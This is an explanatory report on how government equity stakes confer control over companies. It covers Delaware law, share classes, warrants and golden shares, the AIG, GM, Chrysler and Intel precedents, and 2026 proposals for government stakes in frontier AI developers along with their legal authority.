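# Government equity stakes with control rights in strategic technology firms: AIG, General Motors, Chrysler, Intel and the case of an AI developer

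## Shares, votes, board seats and warrants: what an owner gets

A government equity stake is a state's shareholding in a company otherwise owned by private investors. The US federal government has taken its best-known stakes in emergencies. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, it became a shareholder in the insurer American International Group (AIG), the carmakers General Motors (GM) and Chrysler, and several financial firms. According to *Financial Assistance* (2010), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), eight companies received more than $447 billion in exceptional support between the fall of 2008 and June 2010. In August 2025, the government agreed to take shares in the chipmaker Intel. It could use the same legal instruments to take a stake in a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

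A shareholder's power over a company depends on company law and the terms attached to the shares, so the percentage held is a poor guide to it.

### Who decides what

A US corporation follows the corporate law of the state that chartered it, which for Intel and many other large companies is Delaware. Shareholders of a Delaware company elect the directors and approve a few major changes. The directors, as a board, set policy and appoint the chief executive, who runs operations with the other officers. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter (the founding document, or certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Even a shareholder with 90 percent of the votes has no right to give an engineer an order, because day-to-day authority belongs to the board alone, according to Open Casebook, an online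 law textbook.

A majority shareholder can change the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, shareholders elect directors every year, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. A holder with 51 percent can therefore fill every seat, even against a rival with 49 percent. A majority can also remove directors at any time, with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, where only some seats come up for election each year and shareholders need cause to remove a director unless the charter provides otherwise.

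Shareholders vote directly on a few decisions. A charter amendment must first be proposed by the board, and under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter it then generally needs a majority of all voting shares in existence. This is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast, because shares that are not voted count, in effect, as votes against. The Delaware Code sets the same threshold for mergers, and its *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter sets it for selling substantially all the company's assets or closing it down. If a fifth of the shares are not voted, a holder of 30 percent can block a merger alone, because the yes votes can reach at most 50 percent and the law requires more than that. For a listed company that is changing only the number of shares it may issue, Delaware requires just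 more votes for than against.

Even a shareholder who picks the whole board does not command it. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes as loyalty and care toward the corporation and its stockholders. A director chosen by a government department owes the same duties. The director may well share the department's view of what is good for the company, but an instruction from the department is not by itself a sufficient reason to vote for something.

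### One company, two classes of share

A shareholder's economic interest is their share of the company's profits and sale value, and their voting power is the share of votes they can cast. The two are equal in a company with only one kind of common stock, the ordinary shares that are paid last if the company fails. Many technology companies have separated the two. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* cites Facebook and Google as examples of firms that issued their founders shares with ten votes each, while the public got shares with one vote or none.

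A hypothetical company, Northgate, has 10 million shares, each with the same claim on profits. The public holds 9 million Class A shares with one vote each, and the founders hold 1 million Class B shares with ten votes each. The founders have a claim on only 10 percent of the profits, but they cast 10 million of the 19 million votes, or 52.6 percent, which is enough to choose the board.

If a government bought every Class A share on the market, it would own 90 percent of the company's profits and value but have only 47.4 percent of the votes. It could not elect any directors if the founders opposed its candidates. Northgate would also have no new money to invest, because the government's payment would go to the previous shareholders.

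Alternatively, Northgate can issue new shares to the government. The company then gets the cash, and the existing holders own a smaller percentage of the company because there are more shares, which is called dilution. The board can approve the issue if the charter authorizes enough shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, the directors' judgment of the value the company received for the shares is conclusive unless there was actual fraud. A board that wants the state as an investor therefore has considerable discretion over the price.

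### Preferred stock

Preferred stock takes priority over common stock, usually for dividends and for whatever remains if the company closes. Nearly all its other terms can be set by the company. Under Delaware law, preferred stock can carry full, limited or no voting rights, and it can be convertible into common stock at a stated rate. The charter can also authorize the board to write the terms of a new series on its own.

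The government's crisis-era preferred shares carried very different voting rights. GAO describes its preferred shares in Bank of America as having no votes except in limited circumstances. At AIG, preferred stock carried control. PropertyCasualty360 (2008), an insurance trade publication, reported that AIG had notified its shareholders that it was giving the government a 79.9 percent preferred interest in exchange for an $85 billion loan, without seeking their approval. The stake AIG finally issued was 100,000 convertible preferred shares representing about 77.9 percent of the company, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions*. Three independent trustees held the shares for the benefit of the US Treasury and voted them. An official reading a term sheet should look at the votes per share and the conversion rate, because the number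 of shares alone is almost uninformative.

### A warrant in round numbers

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from the company at a fixed price. It carries no votes until the holder uses it.

Suppose Northgate gives the government a warrant for 2.5 million new Class A shares at $20 each. If the shares trade at $15, the government leaves the warrant in the drawer and loses nothing on it. If they trade at $30, the arithmetic runs as follows (ignoring any allowance the market has already made for the warrant):

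- Before exercise, 10 million shares at $30 make the company worth $300 million.
- The government pays in $50 million, which brings the value to $350 million.
- There are now 12.5 million shares, worth $28 each.
- The government has paid $20 for something worth $28, a gain of $8 a share or $20 million.

That $20 million comes from the other shareholders, whose 10 million shares have gone from $300 million to $280 million.

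The government now has 20 percent of the economic interest and 11.6 percent of the votes (2.5 million of 21.5 million). The founders' share of the votes has fallen from 52.6 percent to 46.5 percent, so they have lost their majority. If all the public shareholders voted against the founders, the government's votes would decide the outcome.

A warrant can also come with a condition. Under the agreement in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government can use its warrants only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Such a condition makes a warrant work as a penalty clause, because selling the business would let the government buy shares at $20, and the other shareholders would bear the difference if the market price were higher.

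### Seats and vetoes

A director sees the board's papers, can question the chief executive and has a vote. Most boards have nine or so votes, so a single director can learn of a decision but not block it. A company's charter can give a favored investor more power by letting a class of stock elect its own directors, whom only that class can remove without cause, and by giving those directors more than one vote each. An investor who wants information without a director's responsibilities may prefer a board observer, who attends meetings and receives papers under a contract but cannot vote. The observer's access depends on that contract, and companies commonly keep the right to exclude observers from sensitive items.

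An investor can instead seek a veto over particular decisions, and US law offers two main ways to get one. One is a golden share, a share of little or no economic value that carries a veto over named decisions. Delaware's statute does not use the phrase, but it allows a class of stock to have "special rights", and a class can consist of one share. Those rights may depend on outside events, including a determination by any person or body. A charter could therefore provide for a veto that takes effect only when, say, a cabinet secretary declares an emergency.

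The other route is a consent right, which requires the company to get the holder's approval before it takes a named action. A consent right can be in the charter or in an ordinary contract. Delaware confirmed the contractual version in 2024. The Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter lets a company agree with a current or prospective shareholder not to take specified actions without that shareholder's consent. Any part of the contract that conflicts with the charter is unenforceable. If the company breaks the contract, the holder has to go to court under contract law and may receive damages after the event. A contractual consent right is therefore weaker than a charter veto for a government worried about an irreversible act.

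Class voting also protects vetoes written into a company's charter. If an amendment would adversely change the powers, preferences or special rights of a class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it, however other shareholders vote. The holder of a golden share that forms its own class can therefore block an amendment to abolish the share.

The courts read this protection narrowly, though. Seitz (2024), an opinion by the chief justice of Delaware, considered whether charter amendments at Fox and Snap that shielded officers from some lawsuits needed separate class approval. According to Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report*, the court ruled that no class vote was necessary because a shareholder's right to sue is not a "power" of a class in the statute's sense. A government that cares about a particular decision should name it in the terms of its shares rather than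 rely on the general rule.

### Minority, majority and blocked majority

A government with a minority of the votes and no special terms can speak, vote and sometimes decide a close result. Its chance of a board seat depends on the other holders, unless the charter provides for cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder cast all its votes for one candidate. If nine seats are up for election, just over a tenth of the votes then guarantees one of them. Delaware law can also treat a minority holder as a controlling shareholder. Its definition covers anyone who has a majority of the votes or a right to choose most of the board. It also covers a holder with at least a third of the votes and managerial authority, if the two together give it power equivalent to a majority holder's.

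An owner with a majority of the votes can elect the board and, through it, choose the chief executive. But when a controlling shareholder does business with its own company, other shareholders can sue for breach of fiduciary duty. Delaware law protects the deal if an independent committee of directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders properly approved it, or if it was fair. A government that buys from a company it controls would often face this problem.

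The government needs a very large new issue of shares to gain a voting majority at Northgate while the founders keep their shares. If it receives 21 million new Class A shares, it has 68 percent of the economic interest and 21 million of 40 million votes, or 52.5 percent. The charter must first authorize that many shares, and the affected class may be entitled to a separate vote on an increase. AIG had to ask its shareholders to approve such an increase after the rescue. Its *Proxy Statement* (2009) contains a proposal to raise its authorized common stock from 5 billion shares to 9.225 billion.

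As Northgate's new majority holder, the government can elect the directors, but it cannot cut the founders' ten votes a share to one, because that amendment needs a majority of Class B and the founders own all of Class B. If the charter also lets Class B elect five of the nine directors, the government can fill only four seats with its 52.5 percent, and the founders still control the board. Anyone designing a stake has to check the charter for such provisions before settling on a percentage.

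### The four US cases

The government's stakes in Chrysler and Intel were almost the same size but came with different rights. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009) records a stake of 9.85 percent in the new Chrysler, and by mid-2010 government-designated directors held three of its nine board seats. Intel announced a 9.9 percent government holding with no board representation and no other governance or information rights. This is a passive stake, meaning its owner has agreed not to seek board seats or influence over management. The number of board seats can also understate an owner's control. At AIG, GAO found only two government-designated directors among 13, although the trustees then had enough votes to elect the whole board.

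| Company | Date | Government's percentage | Instrument | Board rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Loan agreed September 2008; shares issued March 2009 | 79.9 as first announced; about 77.9 as issued | Convertible preferred stock with votes, held in a trust | Trustees vote in all director elections; 2 of 13 directors government-designated in mid-2010 |
| General Motors | July 2009 | 60.8 | Common stock, plus $2.1 billion of preferred stock | 10 of 13 directors government-designated in mid-2010 |
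| Chrysler | June 2009 | 9.85 | Common equity with votes | 3 of 9 directors government-designated in mid-2010 |
| Intel | August 2025 | 9.9 | Common stock, plus conditional warrants for about 5 percent more | None; the government votes as the board recommends, with limited exceptions |

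## Deciding what the stake is for

The terms of a government stake follow from its purpose. Common purposes are getting taxpayers' money back after a rescue, sharing a company's gains with the public, keeping a supplier in the country, and controlling what the company does. A single deal can serve several of these, but terms that suit one purpose are often useless or harmful for another.

| Purpose | What the stake needs | What it can do without | When the government can leave |
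|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying a rescue | Priority over common stock, warrants, freedom to sell | Votes, unless a bad board could lose the money | Once it has recovered the money |
| Sharing gains | A large economic interest that pays dividends or that the government can sell | Votes and board seats | Never, if the payments are to continue |
| Keeping a supplier | A veto or penalty on selling, closing or moving named operations | A large economic interest | When there are other suppliers |
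| Controlling conduct | Information, plus votes, board seats or vetoes | Almost any economic interest | When ordinary regulation can do the job |

The government took stakes in 2008 and 2009 to rescue companies, but it has taken the newer ones mostly to secure supply. A speaker on Columbia Law School's podcast *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026) said that equity stakes seemed to be becoming an ordinary policy tool, with three federal departments taking minority positions in companies such as Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America Incorporated* (2025) attributes these stakes to the view that strategic bottlenecks are avoidable weaknesses and that subsidies are inefficient if they earn the government no share of the gains.

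Those two aims conflict. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the government's chip subsidy program under President Biden, objected that the Intel deal turned grants into shares. According to Avi-Yonah (2026), *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, they argued that this could leave Intel at a cost disadvantage against chipmakers that still receive direct incentives. Taking shares in return for a subsidy makes it worth less to the supplier the government is trying to keep.

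### Why money and control pull apart

Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical company from the previous section, is worth $300 million and is about to release a product. A year's delay for safety testing would cut its value to $270 million. A government that owns half the shares loses $15 million if it insists on the delay, while a government with a single golden share loses nothing. The delay may well be worth more than $15 million to the public, but if a fund holds the shares, its managers answer for its returns and will be reluctant to reduce them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* puts a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion AI company at $60 billion, so even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

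Another problem for a fund that depends on dividends is that AI companies do not typically pay them. Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, considers three alternatives. The government can sell shares, but each sale reduces its stake, and eventually there may be no revenue left. It can use a golden share to force the company to pay a dividend. Or it can collect more shares as a tax every year, which could eventually dilute the private shareholders completely. Avi-Yonah concludes that control is the better reason for a stake, and wants the government to hold a golden share in each leading AI company.

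He also warns that if AI does serious harm, voters may blame a government that was a shareholder and did not stop it. This counts most heavily against a stake with no control rights, because the government could be blamed for harm it had no means of preventing.

### The 2026 proposals for AI developers

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Wu (2026) asks which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. Most of the year's proposals aim at redistribution. None is a rescue, and none is mainly meant to keep a supplier in the United States, since the leading candidates for a stake are already American.

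In April 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper whose ideas it described as "early and exploratory". The fund would invest in diversified, long-term assets and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to progress.org's entry on the paper, OpenAI specified no funding formula, size or governance structure. A diversified fund might hold few AI shares, and OpenAI did not propose giving it any say over the companies. OpenAI followed up with research grants for 14 projects, announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One project will compare social wealth funds with other kinds of ownership. The results are due in 2027, and in December 2026 the fund was still only an idea.

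OpenAI's private offer was more concrete. In July, a Reuters story on CTV News cited a Financial Times report that the company had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. Under the proposal, other leading American AI companies would do the same, and the shares would go into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that began with oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the stake at 1 to 5 percent and described the shares as a donation, so the company would receive no cash for them.

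At an $852 billion valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value a year would send each person about $6. The plan therefore needs the other companies to join, but eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported in June that Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest in government equity. A 5 percent holding is also far too small to control OpenAI. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might be hoping for President Trump's friendship or for government contracts. No signed deal had become public by December 2026.

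Trump's own plan is harder to classify because he has given few details. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reported that Trump told reporters on June 5 that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he had spoken to all of the companies. He added that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success, so one purpose of the stake is to win public support for the industry. The discussions concerned shares that companies would hand over voluntarily, and his reported remarks were about money, not directors or vetoes. He had published no plan by December.

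Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is not among the companies reported to have offered shares, though Trump's remark implies that he had spoken to it. Its recent public proposals rely on taxes. The Reuters story mentions a "digital dividend", paid to Americans out of taxes on the AI sector. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding long-term income support through taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Such a tax serves the sharing purpose without making the government a shareholder.

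Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants both the money and the control. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18. The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models above a computing threshold, AI data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of every class, which would give it half the votes but not a majority. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100, because creating 50 would give the government a third. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

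An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. Under the bill, the president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists submitted by the leaders of the Senate and House majorities. No more than four could come from one party. The bill gives the commission five goals without ranking them: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Solvency is a much weaker financial goal than a good return, so the commission would have considerable freedom to give up profit for the other four. The directors it chose would have to pursue the same goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. This would override the fiduciary duty that normally limits what a government's director can do.

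The money side of the bill is much shakier. It authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, and no payout may require the sale of shares. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and the initial payment at more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic works only if the companies pay enormous dividends:

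- Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year.
- Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and collect the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total.
- Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, who support the idea, expect the government's dividends to be in the tens of billions. At $50 billion, the payment would be about $150 a person.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. The commission could press for dividends, but that would take cash out of the companies. It could not easily slow AI down and raise the payments at the same time.

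Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill had one sponsor and went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker. It had not become law by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### The case for and against public ownership

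Wilkins and Tucker (2026) give the fullest argument for the Sanders approach in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, an article for The Nation. Both work at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The money is a fairly small part of their case, partly because AI may be a bubble. They mainly argue that voters have no say in who sits on OpenAI's board, or in whether a model is designed to keep users engaged rather than to give accurate answers, and that public directors would give voters that say. They also like how quick equity deals are, since grants and antitrust cases can take years.

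Their main precedent is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which has used its shares to limit executive pay and promote the hiring of women. This is weak support for their proposal, because the fund spreads its money over more than 7,000 companies and voting against a pay package is very different from stopping a product. They are more convincing on the risks. They accept that one administration might never vote against management and that another might use its votes to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to supervise how the government votes its shares, as it supervises regulation, but that would depend on Congress being willing to confront the president.

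David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until earlier in the year, thinks no safeguard of this kind would be enough. He warned that ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", and that a government in control of AI could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make benefits conditional on approved behavior. His objection applies to votes and board seats, and much less to a fund that only collects dividends. The government already has strong influence over AI developers without owning shares. In the weeks before the July report on OpenAI's offer, the company delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order.

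In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cite that influence as a reason to oppose even voluntary stakes. They say a company that depends on federal contracts and approvals cannot negotiate with the government on ordinary market terms. This objection is hard to answer, because a donation of shares is not much like a gift if the recipient can hold up the donor's next product. They also fear that a government shareholder would gain access to users' data and go easy on companies it owned. "Holding and selling the stake" returns to the latter conflict of interest.

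The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that the Sanders bill would slow innovation, because directors with political goals would overrule commercial judgment and suppliers would compete on their connections to the White House. Sanders would accept part of that charge, since he said in his statement introducing the bill that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The two sides disagree about whether slowing AI would be good or bad, and share terms can't settle that disagreement.

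The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* makes the broader historical claim that government ownership of transformative technology companies, even through minority stakes, "reliably produces" stagnation and cronyism. Avi-Yonah, replying to critics of the Intel deal, cites the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which has had massive government support since its creation in 1987 and now dominates its market. The example only partly answers R Street, because support is a broader category than ownership, but it does make "reliably" hard to defend for state involvement in general.

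A more specific objection is that if one commission chose directors at every major AI company, those directors could coordinate the behavior of rivals. To prevent such coordination, US antitrust law generally bars the same person from serving as a director of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies and requires it to publish its voting record at least quarterly. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban when all the directors have the same goals. Published votes would help outsiders notice coordination, but directors can also influence a company in discussions that never reach a vote.

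The transfer also raises a question of fairness to existing shareholders, whose percentage would fall by half without payment. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who considers the transfer an unconstitutional taking of property, whatever the bill calls it. Supporters can cite the economist Dean Baker's argument, summarized by Avi-Yonah, that a government taking 21 percent of profits through the corporate income tax is already a kind of partner and could take 21 percent of the shares instead. But Baker would replace the tax with shares, while Sanders would keep the tax and take half the shares as well, so Baker's argument supports only a much smaller stake.

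Avi-Yonah identifies the work of law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz as the basis for the Sanders bill. One reason they give for preferring shares to an ordinary tax is that a company can report large gains to its investors and little taxable profit to the tax authorities, but it cannot understate its gains to a government that owns the same shares as the investors. This helps with the sharing purpose, provided the government can eventually turn the shares into cash.

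Direct regulation can substitute for control, too. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a separate bill that would let the government stop a company without owning any of its shares. It would ban superintelligent AI, pause development of the most advanced systems until new safety rules were in place, and require federal approval before companies deployed them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases and that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

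## Finding the legal authority and the money

A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it and can spend only money Congress has appropriated. To take a stake in a company, it therefore needs a law that lets it own shares. Laws that let an agency lend, make grants or sign contracts are much more common, and the government has often tried to stretch one to cover ownership. By early December 2026, no court had given a lasting answer on whether it could do so at AIG, GM, Chrysler or Intel.

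### AIG: a power to lend

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rescued AIG under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. Congress added the section in 1932 so that the Fed could lend to ordinary businesses in a crisis. One early loan, of $25,000, went to a company that needed to pay farmers for grapes and was secured partly by 89 barrels of rum. In 2008, the section did not mention shares. It allowed a loan only if circumstances were "unusual and exigent", five members of the Fed's board voted for it, the borrower provided satisfactory security, and other banks were unwilling to lend enough.

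Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011. After a 37-day trial in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, the judge ruled for Starr on the main question. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2015) held that the Fed could make the loan but could not demand 79.9 percent of the company in return. The court called this an "illegal exaction", meaning that the government took property it had no authority to demand. Starr could have had a claim for a taking, for which the Constitution requires just compensation, only if the Fed had acted within its authority.

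The government pointed out that the Fed could attach restrictions to its loans and had the "incidental powers" necessary for banking. Wheeler replied that an incidental power can only help carry out a power Congress has granted, not add a new one. AIG's board had accepted the terms, but a company cannot make an illegal government act legal by agreeing to it. The independent trust that held the shares did not help the government's case either, since the Federal Reserve Bank of New York appointed the trustees and could remove them. The government's own advisers had seen the problem during the takeover, when one outside lawyer wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

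Starr still received nothing, because the court based damages on what the shareholders had lost rather than what the government had gained. Without the loan, AIG would probably have filed for bankruptcy that week and its common stock would have been worthless, so the shareholders were better off with a fifth of a surviving company. The government kept the $22.7 billion it had made from selling its shares, which it had acquired for $500,000 plus its promise to lend.

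Both sides appealed, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such cases, threw out the ruling. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, Prost (2017) held that Starr lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. When a company issues too many shares for too little money, the legal injury is to the company, even though every shareholder is diluted. The claim therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to pursue it. The court did not decide whether the Fed could take equity.

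One of the three appeal judges, Evan Wallach, would have held that the Fed could take AIG's shares. He reasoned that the Fed had discretion over how to secure its loans and that shares are a common form of security. But a lender gives security back when the borrower repays, while the government kept AIG's shares and sold them. Wallach also cited a regulation that lets national banks take warrants as part of the price of a loan. It forbids them to exercise the warrants, however, so it supports taking a share of the gains but not voting rights. A footnote in Prost's opinion contains better evidence for the government. A few weeks after the rescue, Congress ordered the Fed to report any "warrants or any other potential equity" it received for such loans, so Congress evidently thought the Fed might receive some.

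The question matters less now because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred the Fed from using Section 13(3) to rescue a single company. The Fed can use it only for programs with "broad-based eligibility", and the Treasury secretary must approve each one. A program cannot be set up to help one company avoid bankruptcy, and insolvent companies cannot borrow. Under the Fed's rules, at least five companies must be eligible. In a credit crisis, the Fed could conceivably create a lending program for AI developers in general, but it could not repeat the AIG loan for one of them, and taking shares would raise the same objection as before.

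### The carmakers: a power to buy

The Treasury had a much better law for GM and Chrysler. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of October 2008 created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with up to $700 billion to buy "troubled assets" from financial institutions. The definition covered mortgages and any other financial instrument, including shares, that the Treasury secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, considered necessary to buy for financial stability. The act also let the Treasury exercise any rights that came with the assets, including any votes, whereas section 13(3) had no comparable provision.

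The dispute was over whether a carmaker is a financial institution. The act defined the term as "any institution, including, but not limited to," banks, credit unions, brokers, insurers and the like. Read literally, "any institution" covers a carmaker, but if every company qualified, the word "financial" would have no effect. Congress had also considered a separate rescue for the carmakers in December 2008, which passed the House but stalled in the Senate. President Bush turned to TARP about a week later.

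Three Indiana state funds that had lent money to Chrysler raised this objection in its bankruptcy. The federal appeals court in New York held that they lacked standing to raise it because the use of TARP money had not itself harmed them. In December 2009, the Supreme Court vacated that decision as moot because the sale of Chrysler's business was already complete. As with AIG, the courts did not settle whether the government had the authority.

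TARP also required the Treasury to get warrants from most of the companies it helped. If the company was listed on a stock exchange, the warrants had to be for nonvoting shares or for voting shares that the Treasury agreed not to vote. Congress wanted taxpayers to share in any recovery without the government running the banks. The limit applied only to these warrants, so the Treasury could still hold voting common stock in GM.

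The Treasury's power to make new TARP commitments ended on October 3, 2010, although it could keep and manage what it already had. An official today can still use TARP's wording as a model but would have to find the money elsewhere.

Both rescues gave the government some protection from damages. Car dealers sued over the dealerships that GM and Chrysler closed as a condition of federal aid. In a 2014 decision that Wheeler followed, the Federal Circuit said the dealers had to show that their franchises would have been worth something without the rescue. A government that exceeds its powers while saving a company from bankruptcy may therefore owe very little. It would not have this protection if it took a stake in a healthy AI developer, whose shares would have kept their value without government help.

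### Intel: a power to make grants

The government acquired its Intel shares through a subsidy program, for which the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage chipmaking in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the law behind the program authorizes grants, cooperative agreements, loans and loan guarantees, a list that does not include buying shares. Intel won its main award in November 2024, and in August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to release the remaining money in return for stock.

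Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals* notes that the government gave no explicit legal basis for the conversion. Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* suggests that Commerce used its "other transaction authority", a power to sign agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts. That authority is probably the government's best argument. The program's original call for applications offered "other transactions" as a form of funding, and such agreements can have unusual terms. But flexibility about terms does not amount to a power to become a shareholder. If a court adopted the reasoning of the 2015 AIG ruling, it would ask where Congress had granted that power.

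In a lawsuit, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Intel shareholder Richard Paisner (2026) argues that no law allows the government to acquire Intel stock, so the contract is void and the shares must be cancelled. He also argues that Intel got nothing meaningful for the shares because the government already owed it the money. President Trump helped this second argument by posting that he had paid "zero" for Intel.

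The complaint's own figures weaken it, though. By late June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of its main award and had applied for another $850 million it had already earned. Most of the remaining $5.7 billion still depended on construction milestones, and the new agreement released Intel from them. Getting the money early and without conditions had some value to Intel, even if less than the shares.

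*Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026) reports on documents from the case. According to Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won improvements, including the immediate release of the grants. That may protect the directors from a claim that they failed in their duties, but it does much less to show that Commerce had the authority to take the shares.

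Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf, the kind of claim that the appeals court in the AIG case said shareholders should bring. He first has to persuade the court that asking Intel's board to sue would have been futile because the directors had approved the deal themselves. Justia's public record, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), shows that the case moved from a Delaware state court to the federal court there in April, and that Intel and Commerce both asked the judge to dismiss it in May. Stan gives December 10, 2026, as the hearing date. The judge could dismiss the case without deciding whether the stake is legal.

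Intel warned investors in its August 2025 filing that a court, Congress or the executive branch might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". It added that Commerce could change the agreement on its own to comply with later federal laws, and that no other part of the government had promised not to challenge it.

Commerce has continued with the approach anyway. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) found that, when setting the size of new awards, the department had begun to consider whether a company would provide equity. A company that applies on those terms has less reason to complain of coercion than one whose existing award is reopened, but the department still needs authority to own the shares.

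### Defense money

The Defense Department has gone further with even less explanation. Taylor-Kale, a former assistant secretary of defense who welcomes the Intel lawsuit, writes in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026) that the administration had made about 30 investment deals by July 2026. They include a $400 million stake in the rare-earth miner MP Materials and a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) examines the two laws the department appears to rely on and concludes that the stakes are probably unlawful.

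The first possible authority is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Its Title III lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for the development of production capabilities. The government could argue that this covers buying shares, either because a company provides a "service" when it raises capital for defense production or because buying shares is one way of developing capabilities. Press answers that "make provision" originally referred to contracts for raw materials, and that a different part of the act, which lapsed in 1953, let the government acquire property. The argument from the lapsed part is not conclusive, because that part dealt with seizing property and MP Materials sold its shares willingly.

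The procedural objection is stronger. The president must personally find that there is a shortfall in a capability needed for national defense, that industry will not supply it in time without help, and that the chosen action is the best way to meet the need. He must also notify Congress, which must authorize in advance any spending above $50 million. The president can waive these requirements to avert a shortfall, but Press found no disclosed waiver and no notice to Congress.

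The second law governs the Industrial Base Fund, to which Congress gave more than $8 billion in 2025, partly for "investments" in critical minerals and rocket motors. Although an investment can mean a purchase of shares, in December 2025 Congress listed the forms in which the department could pay out the fund's money and did not include buying equity. The White House had also asked Congress to use that year's defense bill to give explicit authority for equity stakes, but Congress did not do so, which makes it harder to argue that the authority already existed.

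Few people are in a position to sue over these deals. A company that has just received federal money is unlikely to object, and outsiders usually lack standing. Press suggests a possible route for competitors, who can challenge the award of a federal contract and could argue that an agency is not impartial when it owns part of a bidder. No court has decided such a case.

### What could support a stake in an AI developer

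The price alone makes an ordinary purchase unrealistic. Five percent of OpenAI would cost $42.6 billion at the valuation used in the previous section, which is more than the whole $39 billion CHIPS program and about five times the 2025 appropriation for the Industrial Base Fund. Unless Congress provides new money, the government would need to get shares without paying for them.

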